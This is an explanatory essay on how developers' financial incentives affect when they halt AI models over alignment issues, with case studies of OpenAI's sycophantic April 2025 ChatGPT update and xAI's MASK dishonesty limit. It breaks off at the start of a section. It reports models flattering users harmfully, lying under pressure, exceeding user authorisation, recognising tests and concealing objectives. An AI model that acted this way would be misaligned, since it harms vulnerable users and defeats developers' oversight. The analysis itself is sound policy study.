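# How AI developers' incentives affect the threshold for halting a model over an alignment issue

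## The decision to halt a model, and what a company gains or loses by it

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, partly to look for alignment issues. An alignment issue is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of its developer or users, for example by deceiving them, exceeding the authority they gave it, or gaming the grading of its work. Misuse, in which a model does what a person with harmful intent asks, is a separate problem. When testers find an alignment issue, someone has to decide whether it is serious enough to stop for. A developer's halt threshold is the level of evidence or severity at which it delays, withdraws or cancels a model, or stops training it.

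The company that sets the threshold for halting a model over an alignment issue also earns money from releasing the model and loses ground to rivals during a delay, so it has a conflict of interest. How far this conflict moves the threshold is harder to say, and the evidence is patchy.

### What there is to decide, and who decides it

A company has several options between releasing a model in full and cancelling it. It can release the model with limits, for instance to a few selected customers or with some functions switched off. It can also delay the release while staff investigate, or retrain the model to remove the unwanted behaviour. OpenAI in effect chose cancellation when it shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

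A developer is exposed to a model's risks before public release, because its own engineers use the model first. Anthropic told investors in its share-listing prospectus that its Claude models write a large share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted the company's warning that misaligned behaviour in internal use could undermine that work or plant vulnerabilities in the training of later models. So a company can withhold a model from the public for months and, while using it internally, still run much of the risk that worried its testers.

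The decision usually involves four parties. A safety team tests the model and reports its findings. An advisory group of senior staff reviews the report and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, gives formal approval for the release. The board of directors oversees the process and in some companies can reverse the decision. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does about them) had this structure.

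Everyone below the board is an employee and usually owns part of the company, while directors' ties to it vary more. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board, and the directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects.

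### Why alignment findings are left to judgment

Most safety frameworks mainly cover capabilities. They make if-then commitments, under which stated safeguards must be in place before work continues on a model that reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, has a "High" level for biology, which a model reaches when it gives real help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known biological weapon. The level is defined before the model is built, though people still argue about whether a given model has reached it.

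Developers rarely set explicit thresholds for alignment findings, though xAI put a numerical limit on dishonesty. They have no common rule for how often a model may lie, or for how contrived a test can be before its result stops counting. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework came fairly close to setting such thresholds, with levels for what it called instrumental reasoning, but those levels measure whether a model *could* get around human oversight, not whether it tends to.

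There are decent reasons for this. A model's tendencies depend on its setting much more than its abilities do. A model that lies in 2% of scenarios built to tempt it may be harmless in an office, while a model that lies once, unprompted, to cover up a deleted file may not be. A single percentage would make the first model look worse. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested, so a low rate can mean that a model behaves well or only that it recognised the test.

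When a company leaves the decision to halt a model to judgment, it has no fixed standard to compare the finding against. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that organisations in other industries usually set their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then identify and analyse the risks, and only then compare the results with the criteria. Alignment decisions mostly lack a stopping rule of this kind, which people set before they know the results. Instead, the team decides what is acceptable when it already knows both the finding and the launch date.

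### Five points where incentives can enter

A financial interest in release can act at five different points.

1. Writing the threshold. The company drafts its own framework, so it chooses which behaviours count and how much room words like "significant" leave.
2. Choosing the tests. Staff decide which scenarios to run, for how long, and which outsiders to invite. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information.
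3. Interpreting the results. The same transcript can pass for deception, for confusion, or for an artefact of a badly built test. Laboratory studies of motivated reasoning suggest that people lean towards the reading that suits them, often without noticing.
4. Choosing the remedy. An extra line in the model's standing instructions takes an afternoon. Retraining takes weeks. Both count as a fix until someone checks.
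5. Changing the rule. A company that wrote its framework can rewrite it, including when a model is about to fall foul of it.

None of this requires anyone to act in bad faith, which makes it harder to police. Outsiders can compare the documents in which a company writes or changes its rule, but they mostly can't see how it chooses tests and interprets the results. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public information about an evaluation seldom shows whether the company softened or withheld its negative findings.

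### A simple model of the threshold

A little arithmetic shows how an honest, competent company could still set its threshold in the wrong place. Let *p* be the probability that the alignment issue causes serious harm if the model goes out now. Let *B* be what the company gains by not delaying, and *L* the loss the company would itself bear if the harm happened. Releasing makes financial sense when the expected loss is smaller than the gain:

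*p* × *L* < *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/*L*.

The company's halt threshold is therefore the probability *B*/*L*. Society faces the same kind of choice but with different values of *B* and *L*, because customers share in the gain and people with no connection to the company share in the loss.

| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from not delaying (*B*) | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss if the harm happens (*L*) | $2 billion | $20 billion |
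| Threshold (*B*/*L*) | 25% | 5% |
| Expected loss at a 10% risk | $0.2 billion | $2 billion |
| Better choice at a 10% risk | release | halt |

If the risk is between 5% and 25%, the company releases a model that society would rather it held back. This can happen even when the people running the company estimate the risk correctly, because they count only their own losses.

Even formal definitions of risk allow both calculations. Ziosi and colleagues contrast two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations in general, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company could carefully apply ISO 31000 to its own objectives and arrive at something like the 25%.

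The half-billion gain is invented but plausible in size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would lift sales by a tenth, four weeks of delay would cost roughly $0.5 billion in revenue. Profit is a small part of that, and some of the sales would be delayed rather than lost. No comparable figure exists for *L*.

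Two complications affect the rest of this analysis. The first is that the calculation treats *p* as known, when in practice *p* is its least certain number and the people who estimate it would mostly like it to be low. If their estimates are half the true value, a company with a 25% threshold will estimate a true risk of 40% at 20% and won't halt the model. Its effective threshold is 50%, because the skew in the estimates multiplies the effect of the skewed payoff.

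The other complication helps the company's case, because delay is only worthwhile if it produces a fix. Suppose retraining would cut the risk from 10% to 6%. Society would avoid $0.8 billion in expected harm (4% of $20 billion) but give up $1 billion of benefit, so releasing at once would be right after all. A company can therefore have a good reason to ship if more time would not have helped, but outsiders would find that claim very hard to check.

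### Harm too large to pay for

Economists who study accidents have long examined the gap between private and social loss. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied parties who cause more harm than they can pay for. In his example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they can lose no more than $30,000.

In Shavell's model, a party spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident would cause a loss ℓ, the right amount of care, *x*\*, is the amount that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)ℓ. The activity is worth doing only if its benefit exceeds *p*(*x*\*)ℓ, which is the *B*/*L* test applied to society's loss. A party whose assets *y* are smaller than ℓ behaves roughly as though the loss were *y*, so it takes on dangerous activities it should avoid and takes too little care in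 carrying them out. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage.

For ordinary accidents, this does not fit a large AI developer very well. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion in October 2026, and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's share listing the next month raised another $81 billion. Mowshowitz also counts about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, so much of that money is already allocated. Still, a company of that size can pay for a great deal of damage. If its private loss is a tenth of the social loss, as in the invented case, the usual reason will be that victims cannot trace the harm to the model or cannot prove it in court.

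This closely fits the case of a catastrophe, as Anthropic has more or less acknowledged. Nolan quotes its warning to investors that covering one may be beyond the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate".

Insurance is the natural remedy, since an insurer would charge more for a riskier model, but Shavell found two obstacles. First, parties who cannot pay in full have little reason to buy cover. The person with $30,000 who insured against the full $100,000 would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would never have paid themselves. The law can address this by requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets, as Shavell (2005) discusses in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Second, insurance makes people more careful only when the insurer can observe how careful they are; otherwise it weakens their incentive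 to take care. That condition seems hard to meet for alignment, because Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" as the models get better at concealing their objectives.

Shavell's results on negligence may matter more for everyday harms. Under a negligence rule, a party that took proper care owes nothing for the accidents it still causes, so even a very rich party will engage in a dangerous activity too often. If courts accept the industry's usual testing as proper care, a developer that tests like its rivals could have a small *L* no matter how much money it has.

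### Rivals and the price of delay

The simple model leaves out competitors, who affect *B*. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race between AI developers. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus *s*. The fastest team wins, and its *s* is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

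Suppose two teams can see each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can overtake by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it stays behind, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The laggard does better by overtaking whenever *s* × *e* is greater than Δ, so the leader has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/*e* to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution.

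Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that having more teams and more enmity between them both tend to increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also tends to increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This is worrying for the AI industry, where public leaderboards show developers how their rivals' models perform.

The model assumes one race with one prize, but real developers release something every few weeks and can survive being second for a month. For the halt threshold, it usefully shows that *B* depends on the lead. A company well ahead can stop for six weeks and lose only sales, while one level with its rivals may lose customers for good. Close rivals can also shrink the loss side of the sum if a company counts only marginal risk, the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already pose. If a competitor already sells a model with the same flaw, holding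 back a second one prevents less harm. This argument is valid within limits, but every company in a close race can make it at the same time.

### Testing until the model passes

Incentives can also affect how a company tries to fix a model, even when no single decision stands out as bad. Suppose a model has a real alignment issue but, because tests are noisy, has a 20% chance of passing any given test. After each failure, the team makes a minor change that does not address the underlying problem, then tests again. The chance of at least one pass is about 67% in five tries (1 − 0.8^5) and about 89% in ten.

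Retesting a model until it passes makes the pass weaker evidence that the model is sound. Suppose a sound model passes 90% of the time and a flawed one 20%, and the team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is sound. A pass on a single try raises that probability to 82%. A pass somewhere within five tries raises it only to 60%, because a sound model would almost certainly pass at least once in five tries and a flawed model usually would too. Someone who sees the final certificate but not the four failures before it will think the probability is 82%.

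This calculation assumes that the adjustments achieve nothing and that each test is independent. If the team fixed the problem, the later pass is good evidence, and retesting after a repair should be allowed. To judge a pass, the person giving sign-off needs to know how many attempts came before it and what changed between them. It also helps to run new tests that the team has not been working against.

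### Evidence that the pressure is real

The argument so far is theoretical. The most direct evidence of pressure on testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its newest models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with a model that was close to release. Testers of GPT-4, two years earlier, had up to six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Both accounts can be true. The sources were anonymous. They spoke mostly about dangerous capabilities, so the report applies to alignment testing only by analogy, though behaviour that is slow to appear is, if anything, a bigger worry there.

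Going public raises both the potential gains and the potential losses from halting a model, and it forces companies to make disclosures in writing. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and began trading on November 19, after what Ortutay reports was the largest initial public offering on record. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month. It also warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue.

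The warning on its own is weak evidence, because lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to keep the company from getting into trouble for leaving one out. The delay is better evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion, since Anthropic stopped for a month even with a listing ahead. However, it stopped to protect the model from theft, not because of any finding about the model's behaviour.

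Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the prospectus said little about the risks to everyone else. The law requires a prospectus to focus on risks to investors, and that focus also reflects the difference between the company's *L* and society's. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

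Employees of AI developers also have money at stake, because they take much of their pay in shares. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI staff had sold about $6.6 billion worth in one round. Companies can also use shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that, under OpenAI's exit papers, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never enforced them. The people reading the test results therefore tend to get richer when the model ships, though none of this shows that a particular safety researcher shaded a particular finding.

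On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 by the time of Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Anthropic had made the same point in June, when it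 said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but warned that if one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (Pigman, 2026, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*).

It is rare for more than a thousand people in an industry, including some of its leaders, to sign a description of their own bad incentives. Their claim that no company can stop alone is an analysis of those incentives, but it also gives them an excuse, since they are the people who would otherwise have to stop.

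Taken literally, the claim that a company cannot stop alone has also turned out to be false. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, whatever its rivals did. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had judged that it would not. Companies evidently can stop alone for weeks, but nobody has shown that one can do so for a year. This is what we would expect from the race model, in which a developer can delay for safety for as long as its lead over rivals, but not much longer.

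### What a company loses by not halting

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after it announced the November delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This was surprising, given that Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested some months earlier that investors might mark the company down because its legal form obliges it to consider more than their returns. The rise is weak evidence of how investors view a pause, however. The stock had been trading for less than two weeks, rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking were circulating that weekend, and Amodei published a long set of proposals for legislation in the same post as the announcement. He also said that no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay, and investors might react differently to a company that stops because it found something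 wrong. Still, if every week of delay simply cost the company money, the shares would have been expected to fall.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a reason why caution might benefit an AI developer. Amodei asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. He concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real" and claims only that this effect counteracts it. He is describing his own company's strategy, and the effect may not be strong enough to make a company hold back a finished model.

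Employees can also resign over how a company handles safety. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did so in September 2026, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly backed him, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Such departures do real harm to a company whose main asset is a few hundred people with other job offers, but staff can only resign over test results they know about.

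The rest of *L* comes from customers and courts. When asked about models going rogue, an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* listed legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damage to the trust of business customers. Business customers may be the strongest restraint, since they give the model access to their own files and systems and would be the first to suffer if it acted beyond its permissions.

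A company also loses something by withdrawing a model after release, but the loss is fairly small if it runs the model on its own computers. It can switch customers to the previous version in hours, whereas a car maker has to bring back every car. The AI company's main losses are embarrassment and the annoyance of customers who had built products on the new version. Being able to withdraw a model easily is good for safety once a problem comes to light, but bad for safety before then, because the company has less to lose by releasing a model to find out whether it has a problem. Withdrawal doesn't help with harm that has already happened, or with a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) the company has published for anyone to download.

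### The cost of halting too readily

A low threshold for halting can also harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he counts the benefits people miss as a harm of not building AI. In the invented case above, a company that halted over a 2% risk would give up $1 billion of benefit to avoid an expected social loss of $0.4 billion. Delay can also let a developer that tests less take the lead. Axios reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes a blunt version of this argument, that America cannot pause because China will not. His argument is too broad, since it would justify releasing any model, but the milder concern about a careless rival is harder to dismiss.

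Private incentives can also push a company towards halting. Suppose an issue would embarrass the company badly but hurt almost nobody, such as a model that insults celebrities. The company might lose $2 billion in reputation while the harm to society is $0.5 billion. With the same gains as before, the company should halt at any risk above 25%, but halting would leave society worse off even if the harm were certain, because the $1 billion benefit exceeds it. Companies are therefore likely to be quick to stop for problems that are visible, easy to trace and fairly small, and slow to stop for problems that are hidden, spread over many people, or too large for anyone to pay for. Many of the worst alignment issues, such as a model that conceals what it is doing, are in the second group.

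## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT although some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was off. It began withdrawing the update four days later. The stakes were lower than in most arguments about AI safety, but outsiders know an unusual amount about how the company made its decisions, mostly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

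### From launch to withdrawal

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day, when chief executive Sam Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that the chatbot flattered them absurdly. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* in The New York Times. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations, ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

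By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on April 29. It attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. A much longer explanation followed on May 2. The programmer Simon Willison had found the first one "relatively thin" but likened the second to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). Outage reports usually explain what broke, but this one also acknowledged that OpenAI had chosen to release the update despite the testers' doubts.

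### How a reward for approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek the user's approval at the expense of truth or the user's good. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user's prompt reveals. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gives the example of a model that agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 because the user said so. The same mistake made without any hint from the user would be an ordinary arithmetic error. OpenAI used the word more broadly, to include replies that fuelled anger or urged impulsive actions.

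The flattery is an alignment issue because neither the developer nor, on reflection, most users want it. As Fortune pointed out that week, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, already said that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

The behaviour came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

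A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval makes up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever approval makes up more than a third of the total, even if nobody decided to reward flattery.

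Optimisation then enlarges a small preference for flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* discusses a method that generates *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If one answer in ten is flattering and the reward always favours flattering answers, the method picks a flattering answer 10% of the time when *N* is 1 and 81% when *N* is 16 (1 − 0.9^16).

OpenAI had relied on user approval well before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that the company trained GPT-4o on head-to-head comparisons that it showed users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing the comparisons could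 make the model unsafe, according to people who worked on it. Engineers kept using them in later updates.

### What the decision-makers had before them

| Evidence | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidates |
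| Trial on live users (an A/B test) | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users liked it and came back more |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | "Slightly off" |

The table includes no test for sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had some tests for deception and hallucination, but says it used them more to track overall progress than to block a launch.

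Hill and Valentino-DeVries add detail on the last two rows. Engineers had built many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful. In the live trial, one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off because its answers went too far to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly.

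The two accounts differ on whether staff had identified sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged it, though some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told The New York Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which the newspaper reports happened before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was never included in the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the people who approved HH could have known about a specific problem, which is harder to dismiss than a vague feeling.

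### Why the numbers won

OpenAI says it launched HH because of positive signals from users in the trial, and describes this as "the wrong call". The form of the evidence probably contributed to the decision. The trial produced figures that everyone knew how to read, but there was no scale for "slightly off", and OpenAI had no rule for how much unease was enough to stop a release. Anyone who wanted to hold HH back would have had to argue from a subjective impression against measured results.

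The good trial result was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it by measuring users' approval, so the test could not show that approval was the wrong target. Suppose that one update in five is sycophantic, and that live users favour 90% of sycophantic updates and 60% of the others. A good trial result then raises the probability of sycophancy from 20% to 27%. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. Their unease alone would raise the probability to 43%, and if the two kinds of evidence are independent, unease and a good trial result together would raise it to 53%. On these assumptions, the trial result should have made OpenAI more worried about the testers' warning, but OpenAI used it as a reason to set the warning aside.

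The trial also measured return visits, which the company wanted for their own sake. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced systematic tracking of use in 2023, and by April 2025 the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure. One person who worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on user signals had given daily use a "'wow' bump". Yet return visits are an ambiguous sign of quality. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have contributed to these outcomes, or unhappy people may talk to chatbots more.

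OpenAI had other finalists, so by holding HH back it might have lost only HH's advantage over the runner-up, although the runner-up may have had the same fault. But releasing HH also seemed to carry little risk, because OpenAI could withdraw it within days, as it did.

### Harm to users

The update was fully live for only a few days, and very little of the known harm is linked to it. More involves GPT-4o over the whole spring and summer. The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March, and Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died.

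Those reports establish that people had crises while using the chatbot, but not that it caused them, and OpenAI says that question is open. The company later estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a comparable figure for people who don't use ChatGPT, the estimate can't show whether the chatbot caused those signs. It does show how many vulnerable people a change in the chatbot's manner can reach.

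The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who discussed suicide with ChatGPT from March 2025. The newspaper reports that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for tying a noose. His parents allege that OpenAI is responsible for his death. He died on April 11, two weeks before HH came out, so the case concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o and not the decision to release HH. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the case was to go before a jury. Other families accuse the company of putting engagement ahead of safety, and eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), but the claims in all these cases remain allegations.

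### The promise to let behaviour block a launch

In its second explanation, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as formal grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even if live trials looked good. In April it had faced the same kind of conflicting evidence and launched the update. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to experts' spot checks. It did not specify how bad a behaviour must be to block a launch, so the halt threshold remained a matter of judgment.

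By late 2026 there was good evidence that a model's behaviour could stop its release. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra that September because it was less honest about its own actions than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and went beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

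The evidence is less reassuring about ChatGPT's everyday manner, which was the subject of the original promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an update released that August, includes a test that simulates long conversations about self-harm with difficult users. The previous version complied with OpenAI's policy in 96.7% of its replies and the new main model in 90.1%, so the failure rate tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model anyway, noting that undesirable replies had not increased in experiments with live users.

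This looks a lot like April 2025, when one kind of evidence also gave cause for concern while results from live users were reassuring. But the 2026 experiments tested for harmful replies, not just approval, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the May version of ChatGPT had scored only 85.2%. OpenAI also published the bad result. Still, conversations about self-harm are a small share of the total, so a trial on live users could easily miss a rise in harmful replies. OpenAI said it would keep investigating the mismatch after launch.

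Neither that report nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) lists a test for sycophancy, though both include one for the related problem of emotional reliance. OpenAI had published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025. It may still run such tests without reporting them, but outsiders can't check whether it has kept that part of the promise.

Meanwhile, the pressure that had favoured HH grew. GPT-5 was less agreeable than GPT-4o, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying customers because so many users objected. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also describes this episode. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals". OpenAI said that it balanced user feedback with expert review.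 The company still missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### A gap in measurement or a bias from incentives

OpenAI attributes the release to a gap in its tests. This explanation fits the launch quite well, because staff had no score for sycophancy and the scores they did have were good. An update that the most vocal users hate within hours also hurts the company, and OpenAI withdrew it quickly and published an embarrassing account of its mistake.

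OpenAI could track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, but it had no release test for sycophancy, even though its own Model Spec prohibited it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. One plausible explanation is that a business first measures what it earns money from. If so, incentives influenced OpenAI's choice of tests, long before anyone looked at HH. The more innocent explanation is that the field was young, many tests were missing, and OpenAI was already developing this one.

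OpenAI's actions after it learned of the problem are more telling, because a lack of measurement can't explain them. It restored GG, which its chief executive considered too sycophantic, and later restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Each choice had a respectable reason, since users benefit from better maths and adults had asked for the model they liked. The decisions therefore show that OpenAI would accept some sycophancy in exchange for other things, including popularity, but not that anyone misread the evidence about HH.

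Internal records could provide stronger evidence. Incentives would be the better explanation if managers had refused staff requests for a sycophancy test before April 2025 because it would delay launches, and the blind spot would be if nobody had thought to ask for one. A list of past launches on which tests and testers disagreed would also help. A company that merely trusts numbers over hunches should hold back an update with bad scores even when testers like it, whereas a company biased towards release will tend to discount whichever evidence would delay the launch. The August 2026 update, where OpenAI set aside a bad score, fits a bias towards release, but it is one case and the company had a defensible reason. Lawyers for the families suing OpenAI can demand such records, which are probably most likely to become public through the courts.

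## xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty

After its flattering update, OpenAI promised that a model's behaviour could block a launch, but it did not specify how bad the behaviour had to be. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, set a numerical limit. In its Risk Management Framework of August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure, before it could be deployed. xAI kept the limit for ten months. In that time it released at least one model that exceeded the limit, and there is no public sign that it held any model back.

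### How MASK counts a lie

Richard Ren and colleagues designed MASK to separate honesty from accuracy (*The MASK Benchmark*, 2025). A model that gives a wrong answer because it has the facts wrong is not lying in the ordinary sense, so testers have to find out what the model believes before they can count an answer as a lie.

Each question is about a simple proposition. Scale AI, which ranks models on MASK, gives the example of whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was about 11%). The example below uses an invented politician but follows the steps of the real test.

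1. The tester gives the model a reason to lie. For example, the model has to speak for a politician who claims to have nearly ended poverty, and a reporter asks whether the 2020 rate was above 5%.
2. In a separate conversation, with no politician to please, the tester asks the model about the poverty rate.
3. The tester compares the answers. If the model consistently believes that the rate was above 5% but told the reporter that it wasn't, it lied.

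xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) defines the dishonesty rate as the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Evasive answers do not count as lies, and neither do answers to questions on which the model has no consistent belief.

A rate of 50% therefore means that the model lies in half of a set of situations that tempt it to lie, not that half of a chatbot's everyday answers are false. But because dodges and unsettled beliefs count as honest, the rate understates how often a model lies when it has a settled belief and answers directly. For example, if a model lies on 490 of 1,000 questions, has no settled belief on 200 and dodges another 200, it lies on 490 of the remaining 600, or 82%.

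The result also depends on the model's instructions. The post announcing *The MASK Benchmark* reported that telling models to always be honest improved honesty by about 12%. xAI tested Grok 4 with a similar instruction and measured a dishonesty rate of 43%. If the instruction lowered that rate by 12 percentage points, Grok 4 would have scored about 55% without it, above xAI's limit.

### How close Grok came to the limit

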